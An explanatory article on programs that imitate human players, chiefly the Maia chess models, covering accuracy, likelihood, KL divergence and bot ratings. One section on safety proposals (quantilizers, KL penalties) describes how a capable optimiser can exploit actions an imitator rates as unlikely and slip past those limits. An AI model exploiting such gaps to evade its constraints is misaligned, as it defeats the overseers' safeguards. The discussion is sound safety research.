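# How closely game-playing programs imitate human players in chess, Go and Diplomacy

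## Measuring how well a program imitates a player

Human move prediction is the task of predicting the action a person would choose in a given game position. Ordinary game-playing programs look for the action most likely to win, and in chess and Go they now play far better than any human. A program that imitates people should instead choose the moves people choose, including their mistakes. Players want such programs as sparring partners and teachers. The older alternative is a strong engine with its look-ahead cut short, but according to CSSLab, the University of Toronto group behind the Maia chess programs, this seems to produce normal engine chess with a lot of noise mixed in.

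Most of the work concerns the board games chess, Go and Diplomacy. In chess and Go, two players take turns and both see the whole board. Diplomacy is a game of alliances and conquest for seven players, set in Europe before the First World War. Players write their orders in secret and reveal them simultaneously. The no-press version leaves out the messages that players normally exchange. All three games have large archives of human decisions, so researchers can measure fairly precisely how closely a program imitates the players it learned from and where it differs from them.

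How well a program imitates people matters in AI safety because some proposals limit an AI system to actions a person might take. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's announcement *New paper* (2015) describes one such proposal, Jessica Taylor's quantilizer, which ranks the actions in a human-like distribution by expected utility and picks at random from a top share of them. If that share is 10 per cent, the expected harm is at most ten times that of sampling from the whole distribution. Other proposals penalise a system for moving away from a human policy. Both approaches rely on a learned model of people, and their guarantees are relative to the model's behaviour rather than to people's actual behaviour.

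### What the games record

*Aligning Superhuman AI with Human Behavior* (McIlroy-Young and Kleinberg, 2020), the paper that introduced Maia, describes what a test bed for imitation needs. Machines should already outplay people at the task, so that a program's weakness does not limit how closely it can match them. The test bed should also have many recorded decisions, with their context, from players of every strength. Chess easily meets these conditions. Lichess, the free chess site that supplies most of the data, had published 7,949,495,674 rated games of standard chess up to June 2026. Each record gives the moves, the result, the time limit and both players' ratings, and since April 2017 it has also given the clock reading at every move. Archives of professional Go games are much smaller. Jacob, Wu and colleagues (2021) trained the Go model in *Modeling Strong and Human-Like Gameplay with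 KL-Regularized Search* on roughly 73,000 games.

The Lichess database includes games played by engines, especially at the highest ratings. Carlson (2026), in *Matilda*, checked the status of every account and found that declared engine accounts and accounts flagged for breaking the site's terms made up between 76 and 98 per cent of the raw data above a rating of 3000. A model trained on those games without a filter would largely be imitating machines. McIlroy-Young and Kleinberg described the database as almost entirely genuine human play, which seems fair for the middle ratings they studied.

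Ratings turn strength into a single number. Under the Elo system, a player rated D points above an opponent has an expected score of

1 / (1 + 10^(−D/400)),

where a win counts as one point and a draw as half. A lead of 200 points gives about 0.76, and a lead of 400 gives 0.91, which Anderson, Kleinberg and Mullainathan (2016), in *Assessing Human Error Against a Benchmark of Perfection*, call an enormous advantage. Only differences within one pool of players mean anything. Anderson and colleagues put the number of people above 2800 at any one time at fewer than about five; Carlson's Lichess test data contain 105 verified human players at 3000 or higher. Lichess uses Glicko-2, a descendant of Elo, and gives each player a separate rating for each speed of play.

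Players make different decisions at different speeds, so researchers usually filter games by time limit. On Lichess, each player gets one minute in a bullet game, three to eight minutes in a blitz game, eight to fifteen in a rapid game, and longer in a classical game. McIlroy-Young and Kleinberg left out bullet games. They also dropped the first ten plies of every game (a ply is one move by one player) because players know many openings by heart, and moves made with under 30 seconds left, when people may be moving almost at random. These choices affect every score, so a percentage from one test set does not carry over to another.

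Researchers can also use chess engines to check whether an imitator errs as often and as badly as the players it imitates. An engine such as Stockfish searches ahead and gives a player's advantage in centipawns, or hundredths of a pawn, and about 6 per cent of Lichess games already include its evaluations. But Anderson and colleagues point out that an engine may rate one move above another when both lead to the same result, which makes it hard to call the second an error. They instead used tablebases, which list the outcome with best play for every position with at most six pieces on the board. This let them define a blunder exactly, as a move that turns a won position into a draw or a loss, or a drawn one into a loss. Go also has strong engines, but moves in Diplomacy are harder to judge because the value of an order depends on what six other people order at the same time.

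### Accuracy, likelihood and divergence

A policy is a rule that assigns a probability to each legal action in a position. Behavioural cloning is the standard way to learn a policy from records of human play. A neural network takes a position from a human game, often with the players' ratings and the preceding moves, and computes a probability for every legal move. Training then adjusts the network to make the move the person played slightly more probable, and repeats this over millions of positions. The resulting policy, called an imitation policy, is trained without any reward for winning.

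The usual score for such a policy is move-matching accuracy, or top-1 accuracy, which is the share of positions in which the policy's most probable move is the one the person played. *Human-aligned Chess with a Bit of Search* (2024), the paper on the chess program Allie, uses it as the main automatic measure. *Chessformer* (Monroe, Eilender and colleagues, 2026), the paper on the latest Maia model, calls it the standard measure. It is easy to understand, but it leaves out a good deal of information because it depends only on which move ranked first and ignores the probabilities.

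Negative log-likelihood (NLL) measures how much probability a model gave to the moves that people played. It is minus the natural logarithm of the probability of the played move, averaged over the positions in the test set. Lower is better. A model that gave the played move a probability of 0.5 scores 0.69 nats (the unit for natural logarithms) on that position, and a model that gave it 0.01 scores 4.6. Some papers instead report perplexity, which is e raised to the NLL. *Maia-2* (2024) reports perplexity because top-1 accuracy can understate gains in the quality of prediction.

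What NLL measures becomes clearer if we imagine knowing the true human distribution in a position. Write p(a) for the share of people who would play action a, and q(a) for the model's probability. The expected NLL is the cross-entropy, and it splits into two parts:

−Σ p(a) ln q(a) = −Σ p(a) ln p(a) + Σ p(a) ln [p(a) / q(a)]

cross-entropy = entropy of human play + KL(human || model)

The entropy measures how much people's choices vary, and no model can reduce it. The second part is the KL divergence, which measures how far the model's distribution is from the human one. It is zero when the two are identical and positive otherwise.

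If people choose among three moves in a position with probabilities 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, the entropy of their choice is 1.03 nats. Four models of this position score as follows.

| Model | Probabilities | Top-1 accuracy | Matches when it samples its move | NLL (nats) | KL(human \|\| model) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect | 0.5, 0.3, 0.2 | 50% | 38% | 1.03 | 0 |
| Overconfident | 0.9, 0.08, 0.02 | 50% | 48% | 1.59 | 0.56 |
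| Wrong favourite | 0.39, 0.41, 0.2 | 30% | 36% | 1.06 | 0.03 |
| Always the first move | 1, 0, 0 | 50% | 50% | infinite | infinite |

The perfect model gets only half of the positions right, because half of the people play something other than the most popular move. If it samples its moves, as it has to do to reproduce human variety, it agrees with a given person only 38% of the time (0.5² + 0.3² + 0.2² = 0.38). Two people drawn from this population would agree equally often. The overconfident model has the same top-1 accuracy as the perfect one and matches people more often when both sample, although it gives almost no probability to the third move, which one person in five plays. The model that ranks the wrong move first scores poorly on accuracy, even though its probabilities are almost right. A program that always plays the most popular move reaches the highest possible accuracy but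 never plays the moves that half of the people choose.

Nobody knows the entropy of human play in chess, so nobody can use a model's NLL to calculate its KL divergence from human play. But NLLs can still be used to compare two models on the same positions, because the entropy cancels and the expected difference between their NLLs equals the difference between their KL divergences. Percentage reductions in NLL are harder to interpret because the total includes the entropy, which no model can remove. Replacing the overconfident model with the perfect one cuts NLL by 35 per cent, even though it removes all the avoidable error. Carlson reports improvements as percentages of total NLL, so they understate the share of avoidable error removed.

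KL divergence is not symmetric, which matters directly for the safety proposals. Behavioural cloning tries to minimise KL(human || model), which weights each action by how often people take it and so is barely affected by actions that people never take. Suppose a model gives 1 per cent of its probability to moves no person would play and divides the remaining 99 per cent exactly as people do. Its NLL rises by just 0.01 nats. Carey (2019), in *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?*, states that a quantilizer that samples from the top share q of a distribution picks any action at most 1/q times as often as the distribution does. If the quantilizer is built on this model, the moves no person would play could therefore make up a tenth of its choices when q is 0.1, and all of them when q is 0.01. Carey also notes that the learner only ever has samples from the human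 distribution. This is one practical difficulty with the quantilizer, which the Alignment Forum's wiki describes as more of a theoretical tool than a design one could build.

KL penalties have the same weakness. In *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do*, Cohen, Bengio and colleagues (2024) observe that the penalty keeps KL(agent || model) small and training keeps KL(human || model) small, but KL(agent || human) can still be infinite if the agent and the model both give a small probability to something humans never do. They also argue that a good imitator in an unfamiliar situation must give some probability to such actions, because its data do not rule them out, and that a capable optimiser can exploit this. Their theorem concerns an idealised Bayesian imitator. They tested its relevance in an experiment with a language model and considered the result bad but not catastrophic. The Diplomacy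 search methods that penalise departures from an imitation policy, with weight λ, use KL in the same direction as this penalty.

### The ceiling on accuracy

Monroe and colleagues report a move-matching accuracy of 57.1 per cent for their largest model, on 884,049 positions from Lichess blitz games. Some of the remaining 42.9 per cent, perhaps most, comes from people choosing different moves in the same position rather than from the model's failings. In each position, the highest accuracy any model can reach equals the probability of the most popular human move. The average of these probabilities over the test set is the highest overall accuracy a model can reach.

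Economists have met this problem in their own models of behaviour. Fudenberg, Kleinberg and colleagues (2019), in *Measuring the Completeness of Theories*, give the example of a forecast that is right 55 per cent of the time, which would be a striking success for stock prices and a miserable one for the motion of the planets. They propose to measure a model's completeness:

(error of a naive guess − error of the model) / (error of a naive guess − lowest achievable error)

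A value of 1 means that the model captures everything predictable from the information it has. The paper estimates the lowest achievable error by table lookup, which groups all the cases with identical features and predicts from what people did in those cases. Its best model of how people produce random sequences was only 24 per cent complete, whereas a leading theory of choice between gambles was 95 per cent complete despite large absolute errors. An earlier version of the paper, *The Theory is Predictive, but is it Complete?* (2017), found that even table lookup did far worse than perfect prediction when people made up coin flips, so much of the variation could not be predicted from the available features.

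Table lookup needs positions that repeat, but CSSLab notes that the vast majority of positions in real chess games occur only once. One player's choice is weak evidence of how a thousand others would have chosen. Some positions do repeat. Players reach common openings constantly, and some endgame positions with six pieces or fewer appear thousands of times in the data of Anderson and colleagues. A researcher could measure the ceiling in those positions, but most test sets remove the opening, and a ceiling measured in simple endgames may not hold in the middle game, when more pieces are on the board.

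Apart from sampling error, any model's accuracy on a large test set is a lower bound on the highest accuracy possible, and its NLL is likewise an upper bound on the entropy of human play. The 57.1 per cent accuracy therefore means that people on that test set are at least that predictable, but it doesn't show whether a better model could score a few points higher.

The ceiling on accuracy also depends on the positions tested. *Predicting Human Chess Moves* (2025), which predicts moves from short sequences of earlier ones, found that accuracy was lowest after about 50 plies and attributed this to the wider choice of plans in the middle game. A weakness of the model in those positions would produce the same dip, and accuracy alone can't show which explanation is right. Test sets differ in which positions they include. Monroe and colleagues use one that omits the first ten moves of each game,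 while Carlson drops only the first ply and so keeps the openings that players know by heart.

The highest possible accuracy also depends on what information the model has. Suppose the people in the three-move example form three groups, each of which always plays its own move. A model given only the board can do no better than 50 per cent, while one also told who is playing could reach 100 per cent. Ratings, earlier moves and the time left on the clock all help to narrow the distribution of human moves in the same way, so variation that looks random to one model may be predictable with more information. Some variation would probably remain even then, since, as CSSLab remarks, the same person might choose differently on meeting the same position twice.

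### Single moves, distributions and whole games

A program can imitate human players in at least three ways, and success in one does not guarantee success in the others. It can match their individual moves, which accuracy measures. It can match the whole distribution of their moves, playing their second and third most common choices as often as they do, which NLL and KL divergence measure. It can also match their play over whole games, winning about as often as they do, making similar mistakes at a similar rate, and taking a similar amount of time over its decisions.

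A chess engine can be weakened to the level of club players without playing like them. McIlroy-Young and Kleinberg tested how often 15 versions of Stockfish, each with a different limit on how far it could look ahead, matched human moves. The limits weaken the engine enough that players of most levels can get a fair game from one of the versions. The versions matched between 33 and 41 per cent of human moves, and all of them predicted strong players better than weak ones. Even for weak players' moves, the strongest version was generally the best predictor.

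A program can also play better than the people it imitates. If it learned from thousands of players and always plays its most probable move, it acts like a majority vote, which filters out mistakes that only a few voters would make. Jacob and colleagues give this as the reason the weakest Maia models seem to outperform the players they imitate when they play close to their top choice. Models of stronger players play worse than the people they imitate, and more random sampling would not help them because it adds errors. An imitator's rating therefore depends partly on how one draws moves from it, which papers that report only accuracy leave out.

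Small errors per move also add up, because the divergence over a sequence of moves is the sum of the divergences at each move. If a model differs from people by 0.05 nats per move, then over 40 moves its side of the game differs by 2 nats. Cohen and colleagues explain such a number as the expected evidence about which of two policies produced the actions. Two nats correspond to odds of about 7 to 1, so an ideal judge who knew both distributions and watched a human play would typically end up fairly confident that the player was human. Similarly, a program with a 1 per cent chance per move of playing something no person would play has a 33 per cent chance of doing so at least once in 40 moves. After such a move, the program faces a position unlike those in its training data. Nobody has measured its accuracy there, because the test positions all come from games between people.

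The tablebase definition of a mistake is exact but covers only positions with a few pieces left. For the rest of the game, McIlroy-Young and Kleinberg convert Stockfish's evaluation into an empirical chance of winning and count a move as a blunder if it lowers that chance by 10 percentage points or more. The blunder rate alone is a weak test of imitation, because two players can blunder equally often but in different positions.

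Pace is the least studied part of imitating a player. People spend a long time on some moves and almost none on others, and in lost positions they often resign before checkmate. *Human-aligned Chess with a Bit of Search* models both thinking time and the decision to resign. Its authors knew of no earlier chess engine that did so, so they had no baseline to compare against.

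## Maia, trained separately on nine rating bands

Modern work on imitating chess players starts with Maia, a set of nine neural networks that researchers at the University of Toronto, Microsoft Research and Cornell University released in 2020. Each network learned from players in one 100-point rating band, from 1100–1199 up to 1900–1999. Single networks that cover every rating have since surpassed them, and Carlson names the latest, Maia-3, as the most accurate predictor of human moves as of June 2026. The original nine are still worth studying because three of them have played the public on Lichess since 2020, leaving a record of whole games to compare with their accuracy.

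### Retraining an AlphaZero network on human games

AlphaZero, DeepMind's 2017 program, learned chess by playing against itself. Its network takes a position and outputs a policy, which assigns a probability to each legal move, and a value, which estimates who will win. Monte Carlo tree search uses both to look ahead, and training then shifts the policy towards the moves that ranked highest in the search. Leela Chess Zero is an open-source version of the same design. McIlroy-Young and Kleinberg kept the type of network but trained it on human games instead of self-play, so the policy learned to predict the move a person would make.

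Each model trained on 12 million Lichess games in which both players' ratings fell inside its band, with 4 million games from each of 2017, 2018 and 2019. The training data excluded bullet games, and each remaining game was cut once either player had less than 30 seconds left. The network receives the board and the 12 plies that led to it. Its policy learns by behavioural cloning to predict the human player's move, and its value learns to predict the result of the game, with equal weight on the two errors. Each model went through 400,000 training steps of 1,024 positions, or about 410 million positions. The networks have six blocks of layers, which is small for a chess engine. A version with 24 wider blocks predicted slightly better but needed far more computation to run.

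To choose a move, Maia runs the network once and plays the most probable legal move, without looking ahead. When McIlroy-Young and Kleinberg added a short tree search, accuracy fell by 5 to 10 percentage points, although Jacob and colleagues later found settings at which search helps. Including the 12 earlier plies in the input raised accuracy by about 3 points. The best move in a position rarely depends on how the position arose, so this gain presumably comes from human habits, such as carrying on with a plan.

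### What the test positions leave out

The test games come from December 2019, a month that the training data did not include. McIlroy-Young and Kleinberg drew 10,000 games for each of the nine bands, again with both players in the same band. Without the first 10 plies and the moves made with under 30 seconds left, roughly 500,000 positions per band remained. With that many positions, sampling error is around a tenth of a percentage point, so even small differences between models are real. (Microsoft Research's *The human side of AI for chess* gives the opening cut as ten moves by each player, twice as long as in the paper.)

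These exclusions make the test cleaner, but they leave out some of the situations where a program and a person are most likely to differ, such as the opening. According to CSSLab's *maia-chess*, the project's public code page, the models play the same move every time, so the bots on Lichess need opening books (prepared lists of first moves). People vary their openings, but the test cannot detect this difference because it begins at the eleventh ply.

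Maia also does not imitate time trouble. In a three-minute game, the last 30 seconds are a sixth of a player's time and may include a good part of the endgame. People make many of their worst moves in those seconds. Maia never trained on moves made then and does not receive the clock reading, so in a hurried endgame it plays like someone who still has time to think. This probably makes it stronger in fast games than the players it imitates, but the accuracy figures do not measure this effect.

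The nine bands also leave out the weakest and strongest players. *Designing Skill-Compatible AI* (2024), which used Maia as a stand-in for weaker players, places a Lichess rating of 1100 at roughly the 20th percentile. McIlroy-Young and Kleinberg report that 10 per cent of players were above 2000.

### Accuracy by rating band

McIlroy-Young and Kleinberg ran the Maias on the same positions as 15 depth-limited versions of Stockfish and eight versions of Leela. The Leela versions came from different stages of its training, so they ranged from nearly random play to superhuman strength. The table gives the band in which each program was most accurate. Leela's ratings are on its own internal scale and are not comparable with Lichess ratings.

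| Program | Band it predicted best | Accuracy in that band |
|---|---|---|
| Maia 1100 | 1200 | 50.8% |
| Maia 1300 | 1400 | 51.8% |
| Maia 1500 | 1700 | 52.2% |
| Maia 1700 | 1800 | 52.7% |
| Maia 1900 | 1900 | 52.9% |
| Leela 1000 | 1100 | 26.3% |
| Leela 2200 | 1100 | 37.1% |
| Leela 2700 | 1400 | 40.2% |
| Leela 3200 | 1900 | 46.0% |
| Stockfish, depth 1 | 1900 | 39.1% |
| Stockfish, depth 5 | 1900 | 35.4% |
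| Stockfish, depth 15 | 1900 | 41.1% |

Every Maia predicted human moves more accurately than every version of Leela and Stockfish in all nine bands. The lowest Maia score, 46 per cent, came from using the 1900 model to predict 1100-rated players, and it equals the best score that any engine reached in any band. Stockfish did worse at depth 5 than at either depth 1 or depth 15, so weakening it did not change its accuracy in a consistent direction. Leela 2700 matched about 40 per cent of moves whether the players were rated 1100, 1500 or 1900, so it did not resemble players of any particular level.

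Each Maia's accuracy peaks at a single rating band, usually one or two above the band it trained on, and declines on either side. McIlroy-Young and Kleinberg do not explain this offset. Stronger players may be easier to predict, since all the models predict good moves more accurately than bad ones. Another possible explanation is that the most common move in a band tends to be the one a slightly better player would make, which the bots' results on Lichess also suggest.

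Training on the right band matters less than the accuracy peaks suggest. On a similar test set, Jacob and colleagues found that Maia 1100 predicted 51.1 per cent of moves in its own band, so using the 1900 model there instead lowers accuracy by about 5 points. The 1100 and 1900 models choose the same move in 65 per cent of positions, and models two bands apart do so in up to 79 per cent. Most of what a Maia model learns therefore applies to club players in general rather than to one level.

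Maia Chess' *Introducing Maia* (2020), the developers' announcement, reports that when a player makes a terrible blunder, such as leaving the queen to be taken, Maia picks that exact blunder more than 25 per cent of the time. If weaker players differed from stronger ones only in making more random blunders, no model could capture an "1100-rated style", because those blunders would be unpredictable. In one position from the announcement, White is winning and can push a pawn to b6, attacking the queen, or capture with bxa6. The push is tempting but throws away most of the advantage. The models for 1100 to 1400 choose the push, and those for 1500 to 1900 choose the capture. The switch may reflect a gradual decline in the share of players who fall for b6, rather than something players suddenly learn at 1500, because a model's first choice changes only when another move becomes more likely.

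### Predicting large mistakes

McIlroy-Young and Kleinberg also trained a separate network to predict whether the next move would be a blunder, again counted as a loss of at least 10 percentage points in the chance of winning. It does not have to predict the move itself. The data came from games that already had Stockfish evaluations. The training set held 182 million blunders and 272 million other moves, and the test set held 9 million of each, so guessing would score 50 per cent.

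One version of the model received only the board. The other also received both players' ratings, the percentage of time each had left and Stockfish's score for the position, all of which a spectator could know.

| Model | Board only | Board and game information |
|---|---|---|
| Random forest | 56.4% | 63.0% |
| Fully connected network | 62.9% | 66.0% |
| Residual convolutional network | 67.7% | 71.7% |

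The random forest, which combines the votes of many decision trees, was the best of several standard baselines. The comparison somewhat favours the neural networks, because the baselines trained on only 3 million moves. The residual network, which has the same general design as Maia, still beat the simpler network by about 5 points. The extra information may also help partly because of how a blunder is defined. A player whose chance of winning is already 5 per cent cannot lose 10 percentage points, so Stockfish's score alone rules out a blunder in some positions.

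Accuracy on a balanced test set is a poor measure of how useful the model would be for warning players during a game, where blunders are much rarer. If one move in ten were a blunder and the model were right 71.7 per cent of the time on both blunders and other moves, only about 22 per cent of its warnings would come before a blunder.

The researchers also tried to predict blunders with the Maia move models, but the specialised networks did far better. This is a little surprising, because a perfect imitation policy could predict blunders too. One could use an engine to find the blunders in a position and add up the probabilities the policy assigns to them. The gap suggests that Maia's probabilities for bad moves are less reliable than its first choices, though the specialised networks also had the advantage of using the ratings and the clock as inputs.

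Blunders were easier to predict for groups of players than for individuals. McIlroy-Young and Kleinberg tested whether networks could predict if more than 10 per cent of players had blundered in a position, using positions that occurred more than ten times. Their best network was right 76.9 per cent of the time. They suggest that grouping the decisions removes some of the noise in individual choices. But nearly all of these positions come from the beginning or end of the game, so the result covers little of the middle game.

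### Playing strength over whole games

Three of the models play on Lichess as the bots maia1, maia5 and maia9, which trained on the 1100, 1500 and 1900 rating bands. If accuracy carried over to whole games, their ratings would be near 1150, 1550 and 1950, the middle of each band.

The bots' actual ratings on Lichess are much closer together. In May 2024, maia1 was rated 1432 in blitz, 1513 in rapid, 1520 in bullet and 1582 in classical games. The middle bot, maia5, was rated 1665 in rapid and 1686 in bullet. The top bot, maia9, had a blitz rating of 1644 in June 2024 and 1686 in April 2026, and a player's blog on Lichess gives its classical rating as 1728.

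| Bot | Middle of its training band | Bullet | Blitz | Rapid | Classical |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| maia1 | 1150 | 1520 | 1432 | 1513 | 1582 |
| maia5 | 1550 | 1686 | – | 1665 | – |
| maia9 | 1950 | – | 1644–1686 | – | 1728 |

The weakest bot is about 280 to 430 points stronger than the players it imitates, and the strongest is about 220 to 310 points weaker in the two formats listed. The two bots are therefore only roughly 150 to 250 points apart, compared with 800 for the groups of players they imitate. By the Elo formula, players rated 1900 should score 99 per cent against players rated 1100, but maia9 should score only 77 per cent against maia1 with a lead of 212 points, the smaller of the two blitz gaps.

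The ratings do not come from a controlled experiment. The bots use opening books, and their opponents are people who chose to play a bot. Someone who finds a winning line against a bot that always repeats its moves can use that line again. But these complications apply to all three bots, so they cannot easily explain why one is too strong and another too weak.

The developers explain only the first half of the pattern. Anderson, McIlroy and colleagues write in *Introducing Maia, a human-like neural network chess engine* that every Maia plays above the level of its training band, because playing Maia 1100 is like facing a "committee of 1100-rated players" whose individual mistakes average out. CSSLab gives the same reason on the code page, saying that the models make the average move of a player at their rating. "Most common move" would be more exact. This explanation fits maia1 and, to a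 lesser extent, maia5, but not maia9.

To see how the averaging works, suppose five equally good players each face the same five positions. Each player blunders in one position and finds the sound move in the other four, and no two players blunder in the same position. Four of the five players therefore choose the sound move in each position, so an accurate model gives that move a probability of 0.8. A program that always plays the most probable move never blunders in these positions, although every player it learned from blundered once in five moves.

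If the program instead samples its moves in proportion to their probabilities, it blunders once in five moves, as the players do. A temperature between 0 and 1 gives a blunder rate between those of the two methods. A temperature T raises each probability to the power 1/T and rescales the results to add up to 1. In the example, a temperature of 0.5 reduces the blunder rate from 20 to about 6 per cent, and 0.3 reduces it to about 1 per cent.

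Averaging removes only the mistakes that players don't share. If four of the five players fall into the same trap, their mistake is the most probable move, and the program plays it every time. This is why the lower Maias still play b6 in the announcement's position, and why a bot can be too strong for its rating band and still make recognisably human blunders.

Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024) worked out the theory in *Transcendence* and tested it on their own chess models. They assume that one of several experts, chosen at random, plays each position in the data. A perfect imitator then plays a mixture of the experts' policies, so its average result equals the average of theirs and cannot exceed the best expert's. Sampling at a low temperature can make it outperform the best expert, provided that always playing its most probable move would too.

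Zhang and colleagues trained language-model-style networks on the written moves of Lichess games, with the players' ratings capped at 1000, 1300 or 1500. At a temperature of 0.001, the models capped at 1000 and 1300 both reached a rating of about 1500, while the model capped at 1500 did not exceed its cap. Most of the improvement came from a few positions in which the lower temperature avoided a serious error. The exact ratings are somewhat uncertain because the researchers measured them in games against Stockfish levels that they had calibrated against the three Maia bots.

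They attribute the third model's result to less varied errors among its players. In positions common enough to measure, players' choices were more spread out in the lower-rated data. They suggest that an average 1000-rated player may be much like a 1500-rated player with random errors added, whereas a 1500-rated player is not simply a noisier 2000-rated one. A majority vote gains less when there are fewer separate errors to remove. This explains why the advantage shrinks from maia1 to maia5, but it doesn't by itself explain why maia9 is weaker than its players.

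Suppose instead that the five players are stronger, and that the sound move in one position looks bad until one works out the next few moves. Four of them do so and find it. The network evaluates the position in a single pass, and if it does not detect that the move works, it may assign a probability of 0.6 to a natural-looking mistake and only 0.3 to the sound move. Its top choice is then an error that only one player in five made. A majority vote cannot correct this, because the model's estimate of what the players do is wrong.

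Jacob and colleagues point to evidence for this account. Playing strength rises much less from one Maia to the next than it does between the groups of players they learned from. The 1900 model seems to play clearly below the level of an average 1950 player except in bullet, where people have little time to calculate and rely more on intuition. They estimate the shortfall in slower games at hundreds of Elo points. The 1900 model was still the most accurate of the Maias at predicting human moves in the original test. This is possible because a few positions in which calculation decides the game can easily affect who wins while hardly changing an average over 500,000 moves.

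Sampling would therefore bring maia1 closer to the level of an 1100 player, but it would not help maia9, which lacks calculation that sampling cannot supply. Jacob and colleagues found that a short search guided by the same network recovers much of the lost strength.

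## Maia-2 and Maia-3, single models for every rating

The nine original Maia networks were trained separately, so nothing in the training keeps their predictions consistent from one rating level to the next. *Maia-2*, the 2024 paper by Maia's developers and two new colleagues, gives the example of a puzzle rated 1500 in which the Maia for 1100 finds a checkmate in one move that the Maia for 1700 misses. Players don't usually stop seeing such mates as they improve, so a teaching program built on these networks would confuse learners about their next step. Maia-2 replaces the nine networks with one that receives the players' ratings as an input. Maia-3, from 2026, keeps that approach but changes the network's design and predicts human moves much more accurately.

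### How Maia-2 uses the ratings

Maia-2 works in two stages. A convolutional network like Maia's first turns the board into eight grids of numbers, each representing some learned feature of the position. This stage does not receive the ratings, so it produces the same grids for a beginner and a master. The second stage uses attention, the mechanism behind language models, to combine the grids. Attention gives each grid two lists of numbers, a query and a key. The better one grid's query fits another's key, the more information the first takes from the second. Maia-2 adjusts every query according to the ratings:

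adjusted query = query from the board + W × (own rating, opponent's rating)

Each rating enters as a learned list of 128 numbers, and W is a learned matrix. The ratings therefore change which features of the board most affect the choice of move. The developers call this skill-aware attention. When they trained the network on Maia's data, it averaged 52.7 per cent accuracy with this mechanism and 51.8 per cent when they attached the ratings to the grids instead. Maia-2 also learns to predict simpler facts, such as which moves are legal and which piece the player moved. Leaving out these predictions lowered accuracy by 0.7 percentage points.

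The ratings come in 100-point bands, with a single band for everyone above 2000. The developers preferred bands to a plain number because players' decisions do not change in proportion to their ratings.

Maia-2 is also the first Maia to take the opponent's rating into account. The original networks learned only from games between players in the same rating band, whereas Maia-2's training over-samples games between unequal players. When the developers varied only the player's own rating, Maia-2's first choice changed in up to 22 per cent of positions. Varying only the opponent's rating changed it in up to 6 per cent. The original Maias for 1100 and 1900 choose different moves in 35 per cent of positions. The gap between 22 and 35 per cent suggests that some of the difference between the old networks came from training them separately rather than from differences in skill, although the figures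 come from different sets of positions and Maia-2 may respond too weakly to ratings.

### Testing whether predictions change smoothly

The developers defined two tests of coherence, using positions that Stockfish had evaluated. A position is monotonic for a model if the probability the model gives the correct move rises with every step up in rating. It is transitional if the model picks a worse move up to some rating and the best move at every rating above that. The table gives the percentage of positions that pass each test.

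| Test | Model | Up to 1600 | 1600–2000 | Above 2000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Monotonic | Maia | 1.6% | 1.4% | 1.1% |
| Monotonic | Maia-2 | 27.6% | 28.5% | 26.4% |
| Transitional | Maia | 13.3% | 18.1% | 20.5% |
| Transitional | Maia-2 | 22.6% | 23.4% | 21.7% |

Maia-2 passes both tests on the mate-in-one puzzle. The probability it gives the mate rises from 0.22 at a rating of 1100 to 0.45 at 1900, and the mate is its first choice from 1500 upwards.

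The monotonic test is very strict, because a single dip of any size at any step fails the position. Maia's networks were trained separately, so their outputs differ slightly even where they are broadly similar, and Maia was very unlikely to do well. Maia-2's lead is much smaller on the transitional test, which ignores dips that leave the first choice unchanged. In positions from players rated above 2000, the lead is only about one percentage point.

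Neither test compares the model's moves with those people at each rating played. A model that gave its top move a higher probability as the rating rose would pass the monotonic test wherever that move was already the best one. Human improvement may also be uneven, since a beginner can play the right move for a bad reason and a somewhat better player can reject it for a reason that is only half right. The tests therefore show that Maia-2's play changes gradually with rating, but they don't show that these changes match the changes in human play.

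Maia-2's gain in accuracy is smaller than the headline figure. The paper reports an average of 53.3 per cent over the three rating groups, against 51.4 per cent for the best single Maia, a lead of almost 2 points. But one would normally use a different Maia for each group. The best Maia in each group scored 51.5, 52.6 and 53.2 per cent, an average of 52.4, which reduces Maia-2's lead to just under 1 point. The improvement in its probabilities is clearer. Perplexity fell from 4.67 for the best Maia to 4.07, equivalent to a fall in NLL from 1.54 to 1.40 nats.

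The developers also ran a randomised trial on Lichess, in which people who challenged a bot played either Maia or Maia-2. Players asked for a rematch after 41.2 per cent of games with Maia-2 and 40.3 per cent of games with Maia. The trial provides little evidence about coherence, because a person who plays a bot at one rating cannot see how it plays at another.

### Squares as tokens in Maia-3

Maia-3 is the version of the Chessformer network trained on human games. The same design, trained on engine games, added over 100 Elo points to Leela Chess Zero. Chessformer is a transformer, a network that uses attention throughout and processes its input as a set of tokens. Monroe and colleagues make each of the 64 squares a token. Each token holds 12 numbers, one for each type and colour of piece, that show what stands on the square in the current position. It also holds the same information for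 the seven previous positions and another 256 numbers that describe the two players' ratings.

Attention alone does not account for where a token is. Designers of language models usually correct this using the distance between words, but distance is a poor guide in chess, where a bishop can move between opposite corners of the board in a single turn. Chessformer instead uses the whole position to calculate an adjustment for every pair of squares, which changes how strongly each attends to the other. In a model with 5 million parameters (the numbers that training adjusts), this gave an accuracy of 55.4 per cent, compared with 54.7 per cent using a fixed code for each square. The model also uses pairs of squares in its output, scoring each move by its starting square and destination.

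Maia-3 has no rating bands. It learns one list of numbers for a rating of 0 and another for a rating of 5000, and mixes them for any rating k in between:

e(k) = γ · e(weak) + (1 − γ) · e(strong), where γ = (5000 − k) / 5000

A 1500-rated player is thus represented as 70 per cent weak and 30 per cent strong, and a 1600-rated player as 68 per cent weak and 32 per cent strong. This method first appeared in Allie, a 2024 chess model that processes a game as a sequence of moves, with endpoints of 500 and 3000. Because the input changes gradually, the predictions should too, but Monroe and colleagues report accuracy and perplexity for Maia-3 rather than the coherence tests from *Maia-2*.

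The training data are Lichess blitz games from January 2023 to July 2025. Monroe and colleagues sorted the games into 22 rating groups, from below 600 to above 2600, and sampled the groups as evenly as the data allowed. CSSLab's *Maia-3*, the public release, lets users set the player's and the opponent's ratings separately and choose a temperature for sampling moves.

### Accuracy on 884,049 blitz positions

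Monroe and colleagues compared the models on the test set that Allie's developers had built.

| Model | Accuracy | Parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Maia-3, largest | 57.1% | 79 million |
| Maia-3, middle | 56.6% | 23 million |
| Allie with search | 55.9% | 355 million |
| Allie | 55.7% | 355 million |
| Maia-3, smallest | 55.4% | 5 million |
| GPT-3.5 | 53.7% | 175 billion |
| Maia-2 | 52.0% | 23 million |
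| Maia (nearest rating) | 51.6% | 92 million in nine networks |

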